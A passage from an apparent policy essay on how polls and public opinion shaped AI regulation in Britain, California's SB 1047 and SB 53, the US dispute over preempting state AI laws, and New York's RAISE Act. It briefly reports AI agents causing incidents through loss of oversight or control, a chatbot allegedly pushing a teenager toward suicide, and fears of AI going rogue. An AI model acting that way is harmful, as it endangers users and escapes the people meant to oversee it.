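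A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendment was meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. People disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much weaker power to gather information once an AI agent has caused an incident through "loss of oversight or control". When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to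 write to her.

Miller, whose company sells AI security, says people widely see the Hugging Face attack as the reason for the clause. Smith complains that the government added it so late that Parliament had almost no chance to examine it. If Smith is right, ministers were hardly using the clause to win over an alarmed public.

Even with the clause, Britain would lack most of what supporters of regulation want. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. The committee treated the public's attitude as an economic problem, arguing that Britain won't benefit from AI if people don't trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. Public opinion can influence policy in this way without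 threatening any politician's seat.

### Why Burnham acted, and what the majority explains

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. He also promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* names his sources as the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI laboratories, two of whom he had phoned that weekend. It also mentions a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had made possible, but it does not mention a poll.

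The institute's directors had set out their concerns in a public letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted their conclusion that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". Outside observers gave a similar explanation for his change of mind. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the *Financial Times*, which described AI as having been "largely peripheral" for him in July, and the journalist Tom Ough, who attributed the change to the cyberattack and the letter.

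British public opinion can't explain the timing of the change, because a majority had favoured regulation since at least 2022, under three prime ministers, and the change came only in the autumn of the fourth year. The incidents and the institute's advice were new. Majority support may still have mattered, because a prime minister who expected voters to object might have ignored the same letter. None of the British figures shows how many people would change their vote over AI, so ministers could also leave the majority unsatisfied for years at little risk.

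The case for the loop is harder to dismiss if it leaves out the polls and claims only that the incidents made news, and the news made AI important to politicians. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July. But this version starts with what AI systems did rather than with a press looking for readers. Burnham also didn't need the newspapers to learn of the danger, because he had the institute's tests and the company heads' own accounts.

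The British government set up the institute in 2023, during the wave of concern that led to the Bletchley summit. Three years later, the institute's letter gave a new prime minister a reason to act. He also gave the institute another £120 million in the autumn budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). This was a feedback effect, though it differs from the one critics describe. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An official body that studies a danger can keep ministers' attention on it long after news coverage fades. Whether that improves or biases policy depends on whether the body's tests are sound, and opinion polls can't establish that.

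## Rival polls on California's SB 1047

In California in 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 promoted rival polls about the bill while politicians were still deciding its fate. Most of the British polls, by contrast, asked about AI regulation in general. The supporters' polls found large majorities for SB 1047, while the opponents' poll found more people against the bill than for it. All the polls took place within four months, so their questions can be compared closely, and their dates can be compared with those of the votes and the governor's decision.

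State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model, according to The American Prospect. Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) says they would also have had to send their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the duties as having a policy, saying what it was and following it.

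### What the pollsters told people

The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned the earliest poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), Daniel Colson's think tank, then ran three more. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports the July results, and its *Poll* reports those from early August. The third, in late August, found 70% support.

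The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the poll's questions but does not name a sponsor. In September, Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor of the bill, published a national YouGov poll, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The same week, AIPI ran a poll it had written with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

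| Poll | Interviews in 2024 | Sample | What respondents read | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test for risks and add "reasonable safeguards"; no opposing case | 77% | not stated | not stated |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability; supporters' case, then opponents' | 59% | 20% | 22% |
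| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | The bill as then written | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
| Chamber of Commerce poll, in Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines on startups and lost jobs; no supporting case | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action, by YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Nearly the same text as in May | 78% | 12% | 10% |
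| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Audits, a state board and lawsuits; opponents' case, then supporters' | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

The text David Binder Research used in May gives only reasons to support the bill, and mentions no cost or opponent. In this description, companies would test their most powerful systems before releasing them. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add safeguards or answer to the attorney general. This is hard to object to, because a company has to add safeguards only after its own test shows that its product could cause a catastrophe.

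The Chamber's poll did the opposite, and it began before the bill came up. The preceding question told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Four in five said it was very or somewhat important. Respondents then read three claims about SB 1047:

- It would create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed.
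- Small startups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats".
- Some people said that "burdensome regulations" like these could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California.

The question ended by asking for an opinion "given everything you just read", but it did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, so someone new to the subject could not have learned from it what the bill was for.

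The claim about startups was misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points opponents misrepresented. The claim about an agency had more basis because, during the interviews, the bill still included a new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Wiener removed the division three days after the interviews ended. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the financial penalties.

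AIPI's July question gave both sides' arguments, starting with the supporters'. Supporters said that future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so California had to make sure developers took precautions. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and push companies out of the state. They said it would most hurt small developers and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and change. The description of the bill also favoured supporters slightly, because it said developers would be liable only if they "did not take appropriate precautions".

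AIPI's poll gave a weaker case against the bill than opponents made themselves. In its wording, opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which is a complaint about people and gives no reason to reject the bill. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li objects more specifically that the bill would cripple academic research, because academics need other people's models and data to make progress.

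Support in AIPI's polls rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%. Among people who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%. Each poll had a margin of error of about five points, so the six-point rise could be due to chance. The polls are not good evidence that the bill was gaining supporters.

The Chamber's poll breaks the pattern of earlier American polls, in which wording changed the size of the majority for restrictions but not which side was ahead. A question that is one-sided enough can reverse the result. The polls used different samples and dates, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but sampling error can't explain the 49-point gap between the Chamber's 28% and the 77% in May.

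### What the joint poll settled

Colson and Ball wrote their questions together after critics had complained about earlier polls. They described the bill more drily than AIPI had in July, listing safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and civil lawsuits by the attorney general. This time they put the opponents' arguments first and made them stronger. In their wording, opponents said the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters gave much the same warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons as in July.

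Respondents supported the bill by 62% to 25%, a margin of 37 points, compared with 39 in July. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported it. This is good evidence that the bill's lead in AIPI's earlier polling didn't depend on putting supporters first or on weakening the opponents' case. It also suggests that the Chamber's result came from how it asked the question.

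Supporters' lead was smaller on two later questions in the joint poll. One added the opposing arguments that AI laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. On that question, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. The other named prominent people and groups on each side. Supporters included Elon Musk, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and most of the state legislature, while opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco Mayor London Breed. On this question, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents.

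The gap between the parties nearly disappeared on the question that named Pelosi and Breed, both Democrats. Only 50% of Democrats sided with the bill's supporters, 18 points fewer than had backed the bill. Among Republicans, 47% sided with the supporters, only six points fewer than had backed the bill. Democrats may have been taking a cue from Pelosi, but the names may explain only part of the drop, because the question also added arguments about the burden on startups and asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill.

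The joint poll's opening question left out the Chamber's main argument, that companies would leave California and take their jobs with them, although AIPI's July question had included it. It also left out the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured people worried about startups. Because Ball agreed to the wording, it was fairer than wording chosen by one side, but he was only one critic, and the Chamber might not have accepted it.

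The published results also don't show how many respondents had heard of SB 1047. The Chamber's poll found that 87% had recently heard a lot or some about AI, but it didn't ask about the bill. If few people knew of it, the 62% shows how voters react to a description of more than 100 words, rather than an opinion they could have expressed to politicians before the interview. That reaction could still help predict how a fair public campaign might go.

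AIPI's July poll suggests that many opinions were weak. After reading both sides, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, and the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. Some people who liked the bill apparently didn't feel ready to recommend it. A pollster could have checked this by asking people whether they had heard of SB 1047, and what they thought of it, before showing them the description.

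The joint poll and the Chamber's also seem to conflict over who should regulate AI. The Chamber found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. A voter who wanted a national law but would accept a state law until one existed could easily choose the federal answer in the Chamber's poll and the California answer in the joint poll.

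### How the numbers reached politicians

Supporters used their first poll to answer a lobbying campaign. In June, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), in Politico's California newsletter Playbook, covered a letter from startup founders opposing the bill. It then reported the May poll's 77% figure as evidence for supporters' claim that the public was on their side. The newsletter named the Center for AI Safety as the poll's sponsor, which gave readers a reason to check the question.

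AIPI addressed its July results to politicians. In its release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, Colson said policymakers "must take note of this decisive public mandate". The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the same poll. AIPI's release said, apparently by mistake, that 73% supported requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic risks. The full results give 67% for that question and 73% for one about emergency shutdown. Supporters were ahead either way, but a politician who read only the release would have had the wrong figure for one of the bill's main duties.

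The Chamber's result appeared in Politico's newsletter just before the Assembly voted in late August. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber had not yet published the full results and quietly posted them later that day. Until then, legislative staff could read that more voters opposed the bill than supported it, but could not see the claims about fines and bureaucrats that came before the question. The newsletter mentioned that other polls had found very different results.

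Wiener replied that it was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A push poll is designed to change people's opinions while claiming to measure them. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, another co-sponsor, pointed out that even this question had not produced a majority against the bill.

Three weeks later, Olle promoted a one-sided poll herself. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) said its results echoed the May poll. The two polls used nearly identical text with the same slant, so similar results were to be expected and the second poll added little independent support. The headline's 80% was the share who wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, and the question offered only "sign it" and "reject it".

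In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises support to 79% (52 ÷ (52 + 14)). The YouGov poll's headline figure could therefore have come almost entirely from not offering an "unsure" option, though that poll also covered the whole country and used more favourable wording.

The joint poll could have influenced only Newsom's decision, because legislators held their final vote on 29 August, two weeks before the poll's interviews. Yet *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from supporters, cites the poll's 62–25 result and says that "considerations like these" helped the bill through the legislature.

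### Passage and veto

Wiener was working on AI legislation before any of these polls. In September 2023 he proposed SB 294, an outline of a law, and AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reports a survey about that outline. The poll results may have encouraged him to continue, but they can't have given him the idea.

The state Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1, while David Binder Research was still interviewing. Over the summer, AIPI's polls all found majorities in favour, and lobbying against the bill grew. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9, so opposition in the Senate increased after the favourable polls came out. The polls might have persuaded some wavering legislators to keep supporting the bill, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

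Wiener's amendments are better evidence of what influenced the bill. After Anthropic proposed changes to it, AIPI polled voters in early August and found that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Colson said that voters rejected the changes. Ten days later, Wiener removed the division anyway, though the final bill had a Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". On this provision at least, Wiener gave more weight to a major AI company than to the poll.

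Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. Courthouse News reported that he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major incident before acting.

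Supporters didn't believe these reasons. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* argues that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, and blames Newsom's wealthy allies. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall attempt and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The American Prospect cites a report that the investment firm a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended, to press for a veto. Eight members of Congress from Newsom's own party had also asked him to veto the bill.

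These connections show that opponents could reach the governor, but not what persuaded him. He might have found their arguments convincing, or already shared their view of California's economy. Still, he vetoed a bill that most of the large companies opposed and that a majority supported in every poll that presented both sides. The industry wasn't united, since Musk endorsed the bill and Anthropic nearly did.

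The polls also gave Newsom little reason to expect voters to punish him for a veto, even if he accepted the joint poll as accurate. In AIPI's July survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 16% said they would be less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. Even the 38% were considering the bill in isolation, and AIPI acknowledged in its September release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

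### SB 53 and opinion in 2025

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September that year, exactly a year after his veto. It requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their models, report critical safety incidents to the government and respect new whistleblower protections. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas the polls on SB 1047 had emphasised compulsory tests and liability. Newsom has since signed laws on independent AI audits.

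Between the two decisions, in June and July 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,601 California adults about AI regulation in general for the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare et al., 2025). Of all respondents, 77% agreed that the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, including 57% who agreed strongly. Fifty-three percent strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed.

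The 77% matches the result of the May 2024 poll, but the questions were different, so the match doesn't prove that opinion had stayed the same. Klaus and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to raise support through acquiescence bias. Their survey still makes it unlikely that Californians had turned against safety rules after the veto. It also found 79% support for protecting whistleblowers who report illegal uses of AI, a duty close to one in SB 53.

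Californians may have wanted rules for different reasons than the ones campaigners gave for SB 1047. Every published question that made the supporters' case in 2024 mentioned biological weapons. A year later, only 38% of Californians included AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72% for privacy, 65% for spam or fraud and 56% for loss of human control. Klaus and colleagues caution that the low figure for weapons might reflect a lack of awareness. But someone who worried most about privacy could have told AIPI that she supported safety tests, even though neither bill dealt with privacy.

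The survey can hardly have influenced Newsom's signature, because Carnegie published it on 9 October, ten days after he signed. Majority support alone also can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other, because majorities supported safety rules before both decisions. The change in the bill's contents explains his decisions better, and so does expert advice. After the veto, Newsom turned to academics for help with new rules, and the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency. Carnegie scholars also contributed to that report, so the survey comes from an institution involved in the policy debate.

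Lobbying alone can't explain the difference either. In 2025, OpenAI argued that companies following looser federal or international guidelines should be exempt from California's rules, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Politico reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway. Public support may have made it harder for him to veto a second AI safety bill, particularly after he had said that the state couldn't wait for a major incident. Showing this would require evidence from inside his office, such as a memo about the polls written before he decided to sign.

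## The dispute over blocking state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a plan to penalise states for regulating AI over the next ten years. The Trump administration and some of the world's richest companies had supported the plan, while most Americans wanted AI regulated. The vote looks like a rare victory for public opinion over a powerful industry. But the administration soon pursued the same goal without Congress, even though majorities in polls still favoured regulation.

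### How the moratorium failed

The House of Representatives first passed an outright ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, the bill could pass with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but only if its provisions directly affected the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving money. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years.

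This gave opponents an argument unrelated to the dangers of AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk. If she was right, a rural state that enforced a law against fake sexual images could have lost its funding to connect remote towns to the internet.

Days before the vote, the moratorium was at risk of defeat. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed it, and The Texas Tribune named four Republicans among its most ardent opponents. If every Democrat joined those four, opponents would have 51 of 100 votes, and losing one would leave them short of a majority. One of the four, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that it would have shortened the moratorium to five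 years and tried to exempt some laws, including child-protection laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of performers' voices.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate agreed shortly after 4 a.m. the next day, and even Cruz voted in favour. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against removal.

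Fewer senators had fought the moratorium than the margin suggests. On the count above, 48 of the 99 votes came from Republicans outside the original four. Some of them had doubts about the provision, including John Cornyn of Texas, who was unsure how it would affect his state's new AI law. Others had little to gain from defending a provision that was about to lose. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues would "prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, which quotes The Hill.

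Republican leaders also had to get the budget bill passed. Tillis and Rand Paul planned to vote against it, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the leaders could lose only one more Republican vote. Some conservatives were uncomfortable voting for a bill that contained the moratorium, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so removing that provision made the bill easier to pass.

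### Whether public opinion defeated it

In an April 2025 poll of a nationally representative sample of Americans, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They write that the Senate's vote matched what most Americans wanted, "whatever motivated lawmakers", but they don't claim that this majority caused it.

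The result doesn't show that most Americans opposed the moratorium. Someone who wanted one strict national law and no state laws could also have agreed that the government should regulate AI strictly. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, may also have raised the figure.

Public opinion also can't explain the timing. The House passed its stricter ban and the Senate rejected a milder one within about six weeks, and the public is unlikely to have changed its mind in between. Blackburn was working on a deal with Cruz over the weekend and left it on Monday night, and voters didn't change their minds in that time either. But according to Axios (2025), advocacy groups did attack the compromise in that time, over a loophole that they said would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists.

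The compromise's exemptions had a loophole, because they protected the favoured state laws only if those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* gives examples of laws that might fail this test, such as a requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Such a requirement applies only to AI, so a company could argue that it burdens AI disproportionately.

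State politicians were the most obvious source of pressure. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general, who called it "irresponsible", and more than 260 state legislators, according to StateScoop. Some of these officials may have been passing on their voters' views, but the moratorium also threatened their own laws, powers and budgets, so they had reason to object even if voters didn't care.

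Senators' own explanations mostly concern state laws and the people those laws protect. In the debate, Blackburn said Congress had failed to legislate on new technology while states were protecting children and entertainers. She repeated this a week later in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025), which cites the governors and attorneys general but no poll. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles as matters for the states. Her fellow Democrat Ed Markey said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

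Markey was clearly thinking of how the vote would look to the public, so opinion may have mattered without anyone mentioning a poll. Blackburn was defending a specific state law, the ELVIS Act, which had passed with the support of an organised local interest, Nashville's country music industry. She was also willing to override state laws once Congress had a replacement, and in her article she looks forward to "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety.

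The vote is a poor test of whether the public can defeat organised interests, because many of those interests sided with the public against the moratorium. They included trade unions, faith groups, more than 100 organisations for consumers and children, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer, co-author of the primer on technopanic, supported the compromise and called it "a much-needed measure", according to Reason. But panic doesn't easily explain the opposition of most Republican governors, whose main stated concern was keeping their own laws.

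### Polls about preemption itself

Republicans soon tried again. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium in September 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that lawmakers were circulating new language. This time, pollsters asked about preemption directly, though both of the polls' main sponsors opposed it.

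Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, hired Tavern Research to poll 2,257 likely voters and published the results on 5 December. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted the Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy. Among Democrats, 61% said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI, and 15% said they would be more likely.

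The group used the poll to press Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who had avoided taking a position. It is unclear whether he had anything to fear from voters. In a general election, a Democrat angry with her representative over preemption would usually have to vote for a Republican, whose party had proposed it, or stay home. The threat would be more serious in a primary, where she could choose another Democrat.

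The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, had warned against preemption several times before it polled the public. Its first poll, in September 2025, found strong support for penalising AI companies for harm to children and consumers. The YouGov poll it commissioned in November asked about using a defence bill to block state laws. Its largest survey, reported in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), covered almost 6,200 people, with extra respondents in Michigan and five Republican states.

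| Poll | Sponsor | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | University | Should the government strictly regulate AI? | 58% agreed |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies, opposed to preemption | Use a defence bill to block state AI laws? | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |
| Tavern Research, December 2025 | Demand Progress, opposed to preemption | Should Democratic leaders work to block the Republican policy? | 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents said yes |
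| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Institute for Family Studies, opposed to preemption | Should states be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home? | 62% said yes |

Toscano and Stone say they worked to keep the questions neutral, and note that several respondents accused them of favouring the AI industry. These accusations are weak evidence of neutrality, since a person who hates AI may think even a fair question is biased towards it.

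Their survey also asked people about quotations from the other side, without naming the speakers. One was from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who wanted to clear "a lot of red tape out of the way" to help American companies win. More people agreed with it (35%) than disagreed (21%), and 44% did neither. The Chamber of Commerce's poll in California had also found that twice as many people preferred federal AI policies as preferred state ones. A question that presented preemption as one national standard replacing 50 sets of rules might therefore have produced a much closer result than one about whether states should be "free" to act.

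Toscano and Stone went further than most pollsters in trying to measure the effect on votes. They told each respondent about one imaginary candidate, a Democrat or a Republican chosen at random, who held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to support the candidate. Even with random assignment, the answers are only people's predictions about themselves, and Toscano and Stone advise taking them "with a grain of salt".

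Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support in the most Republican states, including among Republican-leaning voters, but Republican-leaning voters in Democratic states favoured them. Nationally, Republicans were fairly neutral. Toscano and Stone conclude that no pro-AI position helps a politician, which seems inconsistent with their result for Republicans in Democratic states. Their finding for Republican states is more useful, because a senator from one of them could lose a primary over the issue.

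### The administration acts without Congress

On 11 December 2025, six days after the Demand Progress poll came out, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws in court. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order, which needed no vote, used a version of the threat to broadband funding that had helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate.

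The president's order is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarmed voters push politicians into regulating. The proposal had already failed 99–1, and polls showed majorities against it or in favor of state rules. One explanation is that he faced little political risk, since Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who supported preemption. The order also spared Republican members of Congress a recorded vote, which Cruz had said many of them didn't want.

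The order could not repeal any state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized headlines in major outlets that said Trump had "blocked" states from passing AI laws. Readers who believed those headlines would have thought the country had less AI regulation than it did, and Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that they would then have wanted more. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it did happen, inaccurate coverage raised demand for regulation without exaggerating any danger from AI.

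The administration also put pressure on individual states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without opposition, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the White House on AI therefore didn't end his career, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

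Colorado's 2024 AI law drew lawsuits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on giving people notice. The pressure had less effect elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12%, were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

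### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was still debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

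Hochul first agreed with legislators on amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She then signed it despite the president's order. The amendments softened the bill even though a national majority supported strict regulation. As in California, negotiations changed the law's contents a great deal, and a poll about "regulation" could not have guided those changes.

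The RAISE Act deals with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping to kill a hundred people, but senators had mostly defended the states' right to pass other kinds of AI laws.

### Which dangers carried the argument

Cruz offered a compromise that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Because he had to choose what to concede, the exemptions are good evidence of which objections he took most seriously. Children also featured in a letter to Congress from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "free rein" to release dangerous products.

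Jobs were less prominent. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the union federation AFL-CIO warned that the compromise would leave working people exposed to "AI abuses" for five years. But Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey did not mention unemployment in the reasons quoted above. The public may have been more interested in job losses than the three senators were, since 76% of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

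Extinction hardly came up in the senators' explanations, although 56% of Americans in the UMass poll worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The subject came up most clearly in a plan by the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, to run adverts on conservative channels reminding viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had warned about superhuman AI "going rogue". The group meant to focus on viewers in Washington, mainly to persuade politicians and their staff.

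Voters seem to have taken catastrophes about as seriously as harm to children. When Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring heavy penalties for AI companies, 70% chose an AI persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% chose an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant. Senators may have talked about children because states already had laws to protect them, and because bereaved parents could describe what had happened.

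By September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, state officials had widened their argument. In a letter, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require safety tests, protect state laws and help prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026). Two weeks later, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, but over risks to children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They used consumer protection law, which let them act on those harms without waiting for Congress.

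Congress has also treated the two kinds of risk differently. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers objected. The pair's narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would still let states protect minors but would stop them from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are central to laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

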